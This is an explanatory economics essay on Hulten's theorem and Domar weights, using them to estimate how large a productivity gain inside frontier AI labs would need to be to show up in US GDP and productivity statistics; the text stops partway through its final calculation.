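# Hulten's theorem and why productivity statistics can miss an acceleration inside AI labs

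## GDP, productivity and the question about AI labs

According to Hulten's theorem, which the American economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, a small productivity gain in one industry raises national productivity by the gain times the industry's sales as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), provided the economy uses its resources efficiently. Economists call that share the industry's Domar weight. An industry with small sales can therefore become much more productive while national productivity hardly changes.

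The theorem bears on a current dispute about what productivity statistics can show about AI. Frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models, use those models in their own research, and Anthropic reports that its research now goes faster as a result. US productivity growth, meanwhile, has stayed within its usual range. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* (2026) reported in February that the technology was improving fast but its effect was still largely invisible in the macroeconomic data. Some people take the lack of change in the statistics as evidence that no economic transformation is near. Others answer that the statistics could not show one yet, since the labs are a small part of the economy and research takes time to reach customers.

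### What GDP counts

GDP is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a period, usually a quarter or a year. Counting only final goods and services avoids double counting. Suppose a country has only two firms. A miller grows wheat, grinds it and sells the flour to a baker for $40 a day. The baker turns the flour into 100 loaves and sells them to households at $1 each. The two firms' sales total $140 a day, but GDP is $100 a day, because the price of the bread already includes the value of the flour. Flour here is an intermediate input, a good that is used up in making another good.

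Adding up each firm's value added gives the same total. A firm's value added is its sales minus the intermediate inputs it buys from other firms. The miller buys nothing, so its value added is $40, and the baker's is $100 minus $40, or $60. The sum is again $100. This holds for any number of firms, because every intermediate purchase is one firm's sale and another firm's cost, and the two cancel.

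AI labs sell both final services and intermediate inputs. A household that pays for a chatbot subscription buys a final service, and the payment counts in GDP directly. A law firm that pays a lab for a model that drafts its contracts buys an intermediate input, and that payment counts in GDP only as part of the law firm's fees.

The figures so far are nominal, meaning they are in the prices of the day. Suppose that a year later the baker sells 105 loaves a day at $1.10 each. Nominal GDP has risen 15.5%, from $100 to $115.50, but people have only 5% more bread. To find the real change, statisticians divide nominal GDP by a price index called a deflator. The price of bread has risen 10%, so the deflator is 1.10, and real GDP is $115.50 divided by 1.10, or $105 in the first year's prices.

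Measuring real output is easy when the product stays the same. If a baker finds a recipe that keeps bread fresh for twice as long and charges the same price, a statistician has to decide how much of the improvement to count as extra bread. If the statistician counts none of it, measured real output does not change. This choice matters much more for products that change every few months, as AI models do, than it does for bread.

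### Labour productivity and total factor productivity

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. If the miller and the baker together work 20 hours a day in both years, real output per hour rises 5%, from $5 to $5.25.

That figure alone does not reveal the cause. The baker may have found a better way of working, or may simply have bought a bigger oven. Total factor productivity (TFP) is an attempt to tell these apart by comparing output with the combined inputs of labour and capital, where capital means equipment, buildings and things like software. In growth rates:

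TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth + labour's share × labour growth)

Each input's share is roughly its share of total costs. Say capital's share is one third and labour's is two thirds, hours worked have not changed, and the stock of ovens and millstones has grown by 6%. The extra equipment then accounts for 2 points of the 5% growth in output (a third of 6%), and the other 3 points are TFP growth. TFP growth is therefore whatever growth the measured inputs leave unexplained. It includes the effects of new methods, errors in measuring inputs or output, and changes in how many hours the ovens run.

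The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) gives the official US figures for the same calculation. In the private nonfarm business sector, output grew 2.6% in 2025. Capital input grew 2.7% and labour input 1.1%, so combined inputs grew 1.7%, leaving 0.8% for TFP (the figures do not subtract exactly because of rounding). The Bureau attributed 0.9 points of that year's 2.2% rise in output per hour (labour productivity) to more capital per hour worked, 0.4 to a change in the make-up of the workforce, and 0.8 to TFP.

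The split matters for AI because firms can raise labour productivity by spending more on capital. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs website Indeed, reports that software investment grew 11.1% a year between 2019 and 2024, faster than investment in any other type of asset, and that the Bureau treats this spending as a proxy for AI adoption. Such spending raises output per hour through the capital term. It raises TFP only if the software adds more to output than its measured contribution as an input.

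### The latest US readings

The latest labour productivity figure looks strong at first sight. Output per hour in the nonfarm business sector rose at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity*, a running list of headline numbers. Output rose 3.7% and hours rose 0.1%, also annualised. An annualised rate is the growth over a year if growth continued at the same pace for four quarters, so productivity rose about 0.9% in the quarter itself.

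One quarter is a poor guide, however. Mutikani (2026), in *US worker productivity surges in third quarter*, warns that the series is volatile from quarter to quarter, and the Bureau's revision of the previous quarter's figure from 1.4% to 2.1% supports this. Productivity was up 2.1% from the third quarter of 2025, close to the long-run average, which The Economist gives as about 2%.

US productivity has grown faster since 2019 than it did in the previous cycle. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) puts average labour productivity growth at 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, against 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. TFP, which the Bureau publishes only once a year for the economy as a whole, grew 1.0% a year in 2019–25, against 0.6% in the previous cycle. The latest annual figure, for 2025, is 0.9% after a small revision, down from 1.5% in 2024. Growth in single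 years varies much more than these averages. The St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED series *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) shows TFP growing 3.9% in 2021 and falling 1.1% in 2022. With swings that large, a tenth of a percentage point from one small industry would be very hard to detect.

AI probably explains little of the recent pickup in productivity growth, on the evidence so far. The Economist multiplied the growth in working hours that involve generative AI by the time the tools save, and estimated that AI added 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to productivity growth over the past year. It called even this estimate almost certainly too generous, because the calculation assumes that workers put all the saved time to good use.

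Philip Luck gives a more sceptical account in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He argues that firms kept more workers than they needed through 2020 and 2021 and have since let the surplus go, so output grew faster than hours without any new technology. None of his six measures of AI exposure predicted which industries cut back on labour after 2022 or which saw productivity accelerate, but a measure of surplus workers did predict the cutbacks. He also cites a San Francisco Federal Reserve series that removes the effect of working people and machines harder, in which TFP grew only 0.07% over the four quarters to early 2026.

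The industry comparison is good evidence against the view that AI had already raised productivity across whole industries by 2024. But its productivity data end in 2024, and the labs' claims are about 2026. Luck acknowledges that AI may be having large effects inside particular firms that the aggregate data cannot yet show.

### What the labs report

The clearest recent figures come from Anthropic. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the company's claim of 17 September about its Claude models. In its own post on measuring the pace of AI development (September 2026), Anthropic put the share at under 1% in February and acknowledged that it had used its own models to make the ratings. Anthropic also defined "leads" itself, and another lab could define it differently. The figure doesn't measure speed either, since Claude could lead a quarter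 of the work without the whole going much faster if the other three quarters limited the pace.

An outside estimate of the speed followed in November. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from 12 August to 29 October. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026), METR concluded that by October Anthropic was making in one year the progress that had earlier taken about two. The comparison period was March 2024 to October 2025, and METR thought the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, though it was also very uncertain about that share, and found that growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up.

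This is better evidence than a company's statement about itself, but METR listed several weak points. The calculation relied on Anthropic's own index of test scores, which covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential material, took out most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so the public has to trust METR's judgement more than usual. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He wrote in a statement, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it’s hard to say exactly how much".

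In informal Slack polls, some Anthropic employees gave much higher estimates, saying the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. People may well overrate tools they like, but the figures of 12 and 2 could both be right. A researcher who writes code many times faster still has to wait for experiments to run, and a lab's overall progress depends on both coding and experiments.

Labs and commentators also use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. Two METR researchers describe the confusion in a note on a paper they wrote with seven other economists. Some people use the phrase for any feedback from AI models to the making of better models. Others keep it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself with no human help. The paper avoids the phrase and examines whether the feedback is strong enough for a "self-sustaining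 acceleration", meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up even with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute (the computing power used to train models).

A lab that has doubled its pace may still be far from that point. The extra speed could be a one-off gain, and shortages of data, compute or time for experiments could stop it from leading to further gains. The two researchers do not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also want the labs to publish much more of the data that would help answer the question.

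### Research, products and output

People discussing AI and productivity often fail to distinguish between faster research inside a lab, better AI products, and higher output in the economy. The baker example helps to separate them. Suppose a third firm designs ovens, and its engineers find a way to do a year's design work in six months. Research is now faster, but no one has a better oven yet, and the country bakes as much bread as before. When the firm puts a new model on sale, there is a better product. Output per hour rises only once the baker has bought the oven, learned to use it and perhaps rearranged the bakery around it.

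METR's doubling concerns the research stage. Its data included test scores for models that Anthropic had not yet released, which had therefore done nothing for customers. Better products have come in quick succession, but their use is still uneven. The Economist cites surveys in which 41% of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, but only 5.7% of working hours involved it in mid-2025. It also notes that factories gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned the factory floor.

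Productivity statistics measure the economy's output against the inputs used to produce it. Better products affect these statistics only through what customers pay for them and through the deflator, if statisticians judge that quality has risen. Statisticians count a lab's research for its own use at roughly what the lab spends on it, because that research has no market price. If a lab learns twice as much from the same budget, its contribution to GDP that year therefore barely changes.

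Even when a gain reaches measured output, its industry may be too small to noticeably change the national figure. The Tribune's *Software and Gambling leads US productivity gains* (2026) reports that output per hour at software publishers, whose business is similar to the labs', rose 12.9% in 2025. Across private nonfarm business as a whole, it rose 2.2%, less than it had the year before.

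## Hulten's theorem and its derivation

The software publishers' strong year raises a general question: how much does one industry's gain add to the national figure? For total factor productivity, Hulten's theorem gives the amount:

aggregate TFP growth = D₁ × g₁ + D₂ × g₂ + … + Dₙ × gₙ

Here g₁ is the TFP growth of sector 1, and D₁ is its Domar weight, which is its total sales divided by GDP. The terms for the rest of the economy's n sectors are defined the same way. If a sector's sales equal 5% of GDP and its TFP rises 2%, national TFP rises by 0.05 × 2%, or 0.1%.

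Total sales include sales to other firms as well as to households, so both count toward an AI lab's weight. A sector's TFP growth here is the growth of its output minus the growth of all its inputs, including the intermediate inputs it buys from other sectors. The national formula leaves out intermediate inputs because they cancel in the total.

### Where the weights and the proof came from

Hulten proved the theorem in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs* (1978), using weights from Evsey Domar's *On the measurement of technological change* (1961). By the time Domar wrote, several American studies had attributed 80–90% of the growth in output per unit of labour to technological progress and only 10–20% to capital. Domar thought the label "technological progress" was too generous, and his paper opens by listing what else the figure included, such as economies of scale, better health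 and schooling, better management and changes in the mix of products. He called it the Residual to avoid "loaded words".

Economists can calculate such a residual for each industry as well as for a country, but they need a rule for combining the industry figures into a national one. Domar's rule was to weight each industry's residual by the industry's sales relative to the economy's final output. Seventeen years later, Hulten justified the rule by showing that the weighted sum equals the rate at which the economy's production possibility frontier moves outward. The frontier is the limit of what a country can produce from a given amount of labour and capital.

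Hulten wrote the paper because he thought the usual calculations understated how much productivity mattered. When a sector becomes more efficient it produces more, and some of the extra output goes to other sectors as inputs, which lets them produce more too. He wanted a method that credited the original improvement with all of these gains. People now often cite the theorem for a different purpose, as a reason to expect small effects from small industries.

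### A two-sector example

Suppose an economy has two sectors, M for materials and F for final goods, and labour costs $1 an hour. M uses 10 hours of labour and sells its whole output to F for $10. F combines the materials with 90 hours of labour and sells the result to households for $100. GDP is $100, so M's Domar weight is 0.1 and F's is 1.0.

Suppose F becomes 1% more productive. The same materials and the same 90 hours now yield goods worth $101 at the old prices, and GDP is 1% higher, as the theorem predicts.

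Suppose instead that M becomes 10% more productive. M can now make the same materials with about 9 hours of labour, and the hour saved can produce about $1 of goods elsewhere. GDP again rises by about 1%, which is 0.1 × 10%. A 10% gain in M raises GDP as much as a 1% gain in F because M's sales are a tenth of F's.

These figures are approximate because 10% is not a very small change. M actually needs 9.09 hours. If F must always use materials and labour in the same proportions, final output rises 0.92%. If F can substitute between them so that materials always make up a tenth of its costs, output rises 0.96%. For a 1% gain in M's productivity, the theorem gives 0.1%, and both exact answers are within 0.001 percentage points of that.

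M sells nothing to households, so the whole effect of its improvement appears in F's sales. F's productivity has not changed; it makes more goods only because it has more materials. Hulten built his paper on this distinction between the sector where a productivity gain originates and the sector where it has its effect. He defined an "effective rate" for each sector, the growth that productivity gains anywhere in the economy cause in that sector's sales to final buyers. After M's 10% gain, F's productivity growth is zero, but its effective rate is 1%. He proved that an average of the effective rates, weighted by each sector's share of final spending, always equals the Domar-weighted sum.

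### Why the weights use sales, and why they add up to more than one

Value added sums to GDP, but weighting sectors by it would understate the effect of F's improvement. In the example, M's value added is $10 and F's is $90, so the weights would be 0.1 and 0.9, and a 1% gain in F would add 0.9% to GDP. But F's output has gone from $100 to $101 with the same inputs, so GDP has risen by 1%. The value-added weight is too low because F's improvement makes all of its inputs more productive, including the $10 of materials as well as the $90 of labour.

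If M and F both improve by 1%, GDP rises by 0.1% + 1.0%, or 1.1%. The Domar weights sum to 1.1 because total sales are $110 and GDP is $100. The gap between sales and GDP is much larger in a real economy. The Bureau of Economic Analysis estimates that in the third quarter of 2024, the gross output of US producers, which is roughly their total sales, was $50.9 trillion at an annual rate, while GDP was $29.3 trillion. The weights of all US sectors therefore summed to about 1.7.

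McNerney, Savoie and colleagues (2018) show in *How production networks amplify economic growth* that, in a closed economy, this ratio of gross output to GDP is the average length of the production chains. They compare a flat economy, in which workers make two goods directly for households, with a chain economy, in which one industry supplies another and only the second sells to households. If every industry improves at the same rate, the chain economy grows faster, because improvements at each step lower the price of the final good. In their data on 35 industries in 40 countries, inflation-adjusted prices fell by an average of 1.06% a year because of an industry's own improvement and by 1.65% a year because its inputs became cheaper.

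They also found that GDP per hour grew faster through 2009 in countries that had longer chains in 1995, with a correlation of 0.53. This is weaker evidence for amplification than the price data, because China had long chains partly as a result of doing so much manufacturing, and a country that is building factories may grow quickly for other reasons.

Value-added weights do work if the productivity figures change to match. The productivity manual of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, explains that statisticians measure an industry's productivity in two ways. They can compare gross output with all inputs, as Hulten did, or compare value added with labour and capital alone. The growth rates are related by a simple formula:

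value-added TFP growth = gross-output TFP growth ÷ (value added ÷ gross output)

For F, a 1% gain in gross-output terms is 1% ÷ 0.9, or 1.11%, in value-added terms. Multiplying 1.11% by F's value-added share of 0.9 gives 1% again. From this equivalence, Syrquin (1987), in *Growth accounting with intermediate inputs and the transmission of technical change*, concluded that the magnifying effect of trade between sectors is "more illusory than real", since economists can write the same total as either a weighted sum of smaller rates or a weighted average of larger ones. He is right that the choice doesn't change the total, but an economy with long supply chains does gain more than one with short chains when engineers in every industry find a way to get 1% more from everything they use.

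The main practical danger is combining one kind of productivity figure with the other kind of weight. According to the OECD manual, value added in Finland's machinery and equipment industry was 37% of gross output in 1990–98. The industry's productivity grew 2.7% a year by the gross-output measure and 7.8% a year by the value-added measure. Multiplying 7.8% by the industry's Domar weight would make its contribution to national productivity growth look almost three times as large as it is.

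### The derivation

The example relied on the claim that the hour of labour that M no longer needed was worth $1 wherever it was used next. The proof relies on the same claim about every input.

In an efficient economy, moving an hour of labour or a machine from one sector to another cannot raise output. The last hour worked must therefore add the same value in every sector. If it added $1.20 in F and $1 in M, moving an hour from M to F would raise output by 20 cents. After a small productivity gain in M, the two values may differ slightly, and moving a few hours may then raise output. But the benefit is a small difference in value multiplied by a small number of hours. If the values differ by 1% and 1% of hours move, the benefit is at most about 0.01% of the value of those sectors' labour, which is negligible next to the productivity gain itself.

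*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) derives Hulten's theorem from the envelope theorem. By that theorem, when someone has already made the best possible choices, the effect of a small outside change is its direct effect with those choices held fixed. This applies to a competitive economy without distortions because the market allocation is the one that a planner maximising output would choose. A 1% productivity gain in a sector directly yields 1% more of its product from the same inputs, which is worth 1% of the sector's sales. Dividing that value by GDP gives Hulten's theorem.

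Hulten reached the formula through the accounts, which takes longer but shows what happens to the intermediate inputs. The proof starts with a single sector. Its output can grow because it uses more inputs or because it becomes more productive. At the starting prices:

value of the change in output = value of the change in inputs + productivity growth × sales

M's productivity rises by 10% and its labour stays at 10 hours, so the value of its output rises by $0 from inputs plus 10% × $10 from productivity, or $1. If F uses all the extra materials, its inputs rise by $1 and its productivity doesn't change, so its output also rises by $1.

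Now add up this equation for every sector. The changes in output on the left sum to $2, but $1 of that is extra materials that M sold to F. The same $1 appears on the right as F's extra input. Taking it off both sides leaves $1 of extra final goods on the left and $1 of productivity gain on the right. This works for any number of sectors, because each unit of an intermediate input is some sector's output and another sector's input, with the same price in both places. What remains is:

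value of the change in final output = value of the change in labour and capital + the sum of each sector's productivity growth × its sales

Dividing everything by GDP turns the left side into real GDP growth. The labour and capital term becomes the growth of each input times its share of GDP. Moving that term to the left gives output growth minus the growth of combined inputs, which is aggregate TFP growth. Each sector's sales divided by GDP is its Domar weight, so the right side is the sum in the theorem.

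Movements of labour between sectors cancel out at the same stage as the materials. When an hour moves from M to F, the labour input falls by $1 in M's equation and rises by $1 in F's, so the total does not change.

### The conditions

Each condition of the theorem has a specific job in the proof:

- Competitive prices. Firms take prices as given and pay each input what its last unit adds to output, so market prices correctly measure the effect of using more or less of an input.
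- Constant returns to scale. Doubling all inputs doubles output, so payments to inputs use up the whole of a sector's sales and growth in size alone cannot pass for a gain in productivity.
- No distortions or spillovers. A tax, a monopoly's markup or a benefit that firms receive without paying for it would make an input worth more in one place than another, and movements between sectors would then no longer cancel.
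- A closed economy. Every intermediate input comes from a domestic sector, so all the purchases cancel when the sectors' equations are added together.
- Small changes. Prices and sales shares can stay at their starting values throughout the calculation.

Some of these assumptions are less restrictive than they look. Baqaee and Farhi note that economists can represent a sector with decreasing returns as one with constant returns and an extra input in fixed supply, such as land, which earns what would otherwise be profit. Hulten first assumed that each sector makes one product and that technical progress raises the productivity of all its inputs equally, then dropped both assumptions in a more general proof.

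*Estimating industry-level multifactor productivity for the market-sector industries in Australia* (Zheng, 2004), a paper from Australia's statistics bureau, shows that Domar's formula can hold even when industries pay different prices for labour and capital, which some economists disputed. It holds if, for example, statisticians value each industry's labour at that industry's own wage. A worker's move from a low-wage to a high-wage industry then counts as an increase in labour input, not as productivity growth.

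Imports complicate this calculation. If F buys its $10 of materials from abroad, GDP is $90, and a 1% gain in F, still worth $1, adds 1.1% to GDP. Zheng describes an alternative that treats imported materials as an outside input, like labour and capital, and measures output as everything the country delivers to final buyers. That total is $100, so the same gain adds 1%. Both figures are correct for their definitions of output, and Zheng thought that economists had not yet settled on one method.

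Baqaee (2025), in *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*, adds that firms must be able to adjust production smoothly. This condition fails when a supplier must be a certain size to stay in business, because it then appears or disappears all at once.

The theorem requires small changes because the shares can shift. If a gain in M makes materials cheaper, F may end up spending more or less than a tenth of its budget on them, which changes M's weight as the gain goes on. Nakano and Nishimura (2025), in *The role of substitution elasticity in Domar aggregation*, note that the weights stay constant only in a special case called Cobb-Douglas, in which every buyer always spends the same fraction of its budget on each input. In that case the formula is exact for a gain of any size, if growth is measured in logarithms.

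### Why capital matters to the forecast

The theorem gives the effect of a productivity gain with the country's labour and capital held fixed. Over several years the gain also adds to capital, because a more productive economy has more output to invest. In a later survey of the field, Hulten describes his attempt to measure this effect. US output grew 4.15% a year from 1948 to 1966, and the usual method attributed 34% of that growth to TFP. The share rose to 64% when he also credited TFP with the investment it had led to.

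Ho, Lashkari and Sarte (2026), in *How Do Sectoral Shocks Shape Future GDP?*, work out how GDP responds over time to a productivity gain that lasts for a single period in one sector. In that period, GDP rises by the sector's Domar weight times the gain, exactly as in Hulten's version. People consume some of the extra output and invest the rest. In later periods the gain is gone but the extra capital remains, so GDP is higher by capital's share of income times the growth in the services that capital provides.

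The first period's investment was made to produce these later increases. Ho and colleagues show that, if people foresee the future correctly, the Domar weight also equals the present value of all the extra consumption from a 1% gain, plus the value of any extra capital left at the end, both measured as a percentage of GDP. Adding the later consumption to the investment that made it possible would therefore count the same benefit twice. But a forecast of GDP several years ahead needs to include the extra capital, which the theorem's basic formula leaves out.

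### Why the result surprised economists

Under Hulten's theorem, a forecaster can predict how a productivity gain in one industry will affect GDP using only the industry's sales, GDP and the size of the gain. Before Hulten's proof, a forecaster would have expected to need much more information. According to Baqaee, this would have included how easily buyers can find substitutes for the product, how long the supply chains are, how fast workers and capital can move, and how much it costs firms to adjust.

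In particular, the industry's place in the supply network makes no difference once its sales are known. Suppose M sold its $10 of materials directly to households, and F made $90 of goods with labour alone. GDP would still be $100 and M's weight would still be 0.1, so a 10% productivity gain in M would add about 1% to GDP, as it did when M supplied F.

This makes sense because sales already reflect a sector's place in the network. Nakano and Nishimura write the Domar weights as households' spending shares multiplied by the Leontief inverse. The Leontief inverse is a table of how much of each product the economy needs, directly and through suppliers, to deliver a dollar's worth of each final good. In the original example, households spend everything on F, and each dollar of F requires 10 cents of M, so M's weight is 0.1. A sector that many others depend on sells to all of them, which makes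 its weight larger.

Baqaee and Farhi show the limits of the theorem by comparing Walmart with electricity production. Each had sales of roughly 4% of US GDP, so the theorem gives the same effect for an equal productivity loss in either. But they find that a large loss in electricity production would do far more damage, as most people would expect, since shoppers can go to another store and a factory can't run without power. They explain that two economies with the same sales but different supply networks respond alike only to small changes.

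The theorem nevertheless influenced what economists chose to study. *In Understanding Business Fluctuations Not all GDP is Equal*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes the standard view as one in which industries differ in size but none is special, and argues that Hulten's simplification drew attention away from how industries supply one another. The post cites oil as a longstanding reason to doubt the standard view, because sharp oil price rises preceded almost all US recessions and oil seemed to matter more than the size of the industry would allow. Those price rises were large changes, so they are not evidence against the theorem. They are a good reason for caution about applying it to an industry that is small now but that others may come to depend on.

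## How large an acceleration inside the labs would have to be to show in GDP

Hulten's formula is usually used to calculate how a sector's productivity gain affects national productivity, but it also works in reverse. Dividing the smallest change in national productivity growth that anyone could reliably notice by the labs' Domar weight gives roughly the productivity gain the labs would need to produce that change.

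Calculating how large the acceleration would have to be requires estimates of the labs' weight in Hulten's theorem and of how much national productivity growth varies for other reasons. The calculations here assume that statisticians correctly measure everything the labs produce, including improvements in quality. In practice they miss much of it, so larger accelerations than these calculations suggest could stay hidden.

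### Finding the weight

No official statistic gives the labs' share of GDP, because statisticians sort firms into industries and have no industry for AI. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a US company files before it first sells shares to the public, lists the company under the code for packaged software. Other AI work falls under cloud computing or professional services.

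*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026), a Bank of Canada staff paper, has the most useful estimate of the total. (Anton Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, though he wrote the paper in his academic role.) Korinek and McKelvey started from projections of the electricity that US data centres use for AI. They used the power draw of each type of chip to work out how many hours the chips ran, then priced those hours at the lowest contract rental rate for each chip. This gave $37 billion of computing in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025.

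Some of that computing trains new models and runs experiments, and the rest is inference, or running finished models for users. Korinek and McKelvey had almost no data on the split, so they assumed half each, or $110 billion apiece in 2025. They estimated sales of AI services at 1.5 times the cost of inference, or $164 billion. Adding training to services and subtracting the cost of electricity and labour gives $251 billion, which they call "AI GDP". They compare this to the revenue of US passenger airlines.

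The Bureau of Economic Analysis puts US GDP in 2025 at just under $31 trillion, which gives these possible weights:

| Possible weight | Value in 2025 | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Research payroll | $31 billion (a generous guess) | 0.1% |
| Training compute | $110 billion | 0.35% |
| Sales of AI services | $164 billion | 0.5% |
| All AI value added | $251 billion | 0.8% |

The payroll figure of 0.1% of GDP, or $31 billion, is a guess because no one publishes the total. It is probably too high, since it would pay 31,000 researchers $1 million each. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in total at the end of September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

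The right weight depends on what has become more productive. If labs learn more from the same research budget, the weight is their research spending as a share of GDP, since they don't sell the research itself. That spending is mostly compute, which gives a weight of 0.35%, or up to 0.45% with payroll included. If only the researchers' time becomes more productive, because AI writes their code, the weight is payroll alone as a share of GDP. If models become cheaper to run or more useful to customers, the weight is sales of AI services as a share of GDP.

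The 0.8% figure applies only to a gain that raises productivity throughout the AI industry. It also measures value added, so forecasters should not combine it with gross-output productivity figures, as the case of Finnish machinery showed. The mismatch is small here, because Korinek and McKelvey's total is $274 billion, or 0.9% of GDP, before electricity and labour are subtracted.

Adding the research and services weights together for the same discovery would count its gain twice. A better training method produces a better model, which improves services, so the gain can count as research or as services, but not both.

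### How far to trust these shares

The assumption that compute is split evenly between training and inference is the easiest to check, because one lab has now disclosed its compute spending. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic used at least $5.9 billion of its $8.9 billion compute bill for training, research and its own internal use, and $2.4 billion to serve paying customers. If the whole industry spent two thirds of its compute on research, as Anthropic did, the 2025 weight of training compute would rise from 0.35% to about 0.47%, and the weight of services would fall from 0.5% to about 0.36%. One lab may not be typical, but the sum of the two weights hardly changes either way.

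Korinek and McKelvey's figure of $164 billion for services is more doubtful. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13.1 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Anthropic's was $4.6 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). Their combined revenue of $17.7 billion is about a ninth of the $164 billion.

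Google, Microsoft, Meta and others account for part of the gap, but no one can say how much. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) describes the labs' finances as particularly opaque, because companies such as Google and Meta do not report their AI units' revenue separately. Free use accounts for another part. Korinek and McKelvey measure output from the computing behind it, so their total counts a free chatbot conversation at the same rate as a paid one. This is an advantage for measuring AI activity, as they say, but a Domar weight is a ratio of sales to GDP, and a free conversation brings in no sales. The 0.5% figure for 2025 is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

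### The weight in late 2026

The labs' sales have grown so much since then that the 2025 figures are already out of date. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports, from the company's amended filing, that Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole first half of the year. *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (PYMNTS, 2026) gives OpenAI's revenue for the same quarter as about $10 billion, but this figure is less certain because it comes from press reports of a presentation to investors.

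The two labs' sales were therefore running at $108 billion a year. That is 0.33% of GDP, assuming GDP in current prices grows 5–6% from 2025 to about $32.5 trillion in 2026. Their share was 0.06% in 2025 and 0.014% in 2024.

The sum is a little rough because the companies count revenue differently. According to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a Russian news report, Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. Identical accounting would make the combined share somewhat higher or lower, but still several times the 2025 figure.

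The labs' costs put an upper limit on the weight of their research. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reported that OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, based on audited accounts that he says the Financial Times verified. Anthropic's operating costs that year were $12.6 billion, including a $1.5 billion legal settlement. Even if both labs had spent all of this on research, the total would have been 0.15% of GDP.

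By the third quarter of 2026, the labs' combined operating costs reached about $38 billion, or 0.47% of GDP at an annual rate. Much of this was not research. The total includes the cost of serving customers, payments to sales partners and $2 billion of charges for matching Anthropic employees' donations.

Financial Express reports that Anthropic spent $14.4 billion more on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of the year than in the same period a year earlier, a rise of 329%. This implies a total of about $18.8 billion, of which nearly $10 billion was spent in the third quarter. If two thirds again went to research and internal use, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending for those purposes was about $26 billion a year at the third-quarter rate, or 0.08% of GDP.

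These figures fit the range in the table. A single lab's research is about 0.1% of GDP, the two largest independent labs' sales are about a third of a percent, and the whole industry's share is larger.

### How big a change would stand out

National productivity growth varies a lot from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI, and statisticians also revise the figures. The Bureau of Economic Analysis first estimates a quarter's GDP growth about a month after the quarter ends. That estimate differs on average by more than a percentage point, at an annual rate, from the figure the Bureau eventually settles on. A point at an annual rate is only about a quarter of a percent of that quarter's output, but it's enough to make a weak quarter look strong. Revisions can change the picture for labour productivity too, as the latest one showed.

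GDP growth is also a poor guide to progress inside the labs because the AI industry's spending raises it directly. Carpinelli and colleagues found that US investment in information technology grew at annualised rates of 36%, 20% and 5% in the first three quarters of 2025, mostly because of data centres. Hardware imports offset part of this, but the investment would still have added to GDP even if the labs had discovered nothing. TFP growth subtracts the contribution of capital, so it is a better guide to faster progress.

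Revisions change annual TFP figures less than quarterly GDP figures. The 2025 TFP figure moved by only 0.1 points. But TFP growth is erratic, as the swing between 2021 and 2022 showed.

Those were unusual years. Suppose that in calmer times TFP growth is typically about 1 point above or below its average. Good and bad years partly cancel out, so the typical error in a five-year average is smaller, at 1 point divided by the square root of 5, or about 0.45 points. A half-point rise that lasted five years would be only slightly larger than that. Economists normally want a change to be about twice the typical error before they treat it as real, and for a half-point rise that would take about 16 years of data.

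Recent experience points to a similar threshold. People noticed the 0.4-point improvement in TFP growth since 2019, but they still disagree about its cause.

An extra half a percentage point of GDP growth a year, sustained for several years, is a reasonable threshold for a change that would stand out. It is a fairly low threshold, since economists would still argue about whether the change was real and whether AI had caused it. Even so, half a percent of GDP is about $155 billion, and after five years the economy would be producing almost $800 billion a year more than it otherwise would have, about three times the value added of the whole AI industry in 2025.

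### The gain that the labs would need

For a small gain, the effect on the country is the weight times the percentage gain. Larger gains need one more step. A tripling of productivity is the same as about 110 gains of 1%, one after another. If buyers go on spending the same share of their money on the sector, each of these gains raises GDP by the same small percentage, so the total effect is about 110 times the effect of one. The natural logarithm (ln) does this addition:

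extra national growth = weight × ln(gain)

Here the gain is a multiple, so a tripling is 3. Solving for the gain gives:

gain = e^(extra national growth ÷ weight)

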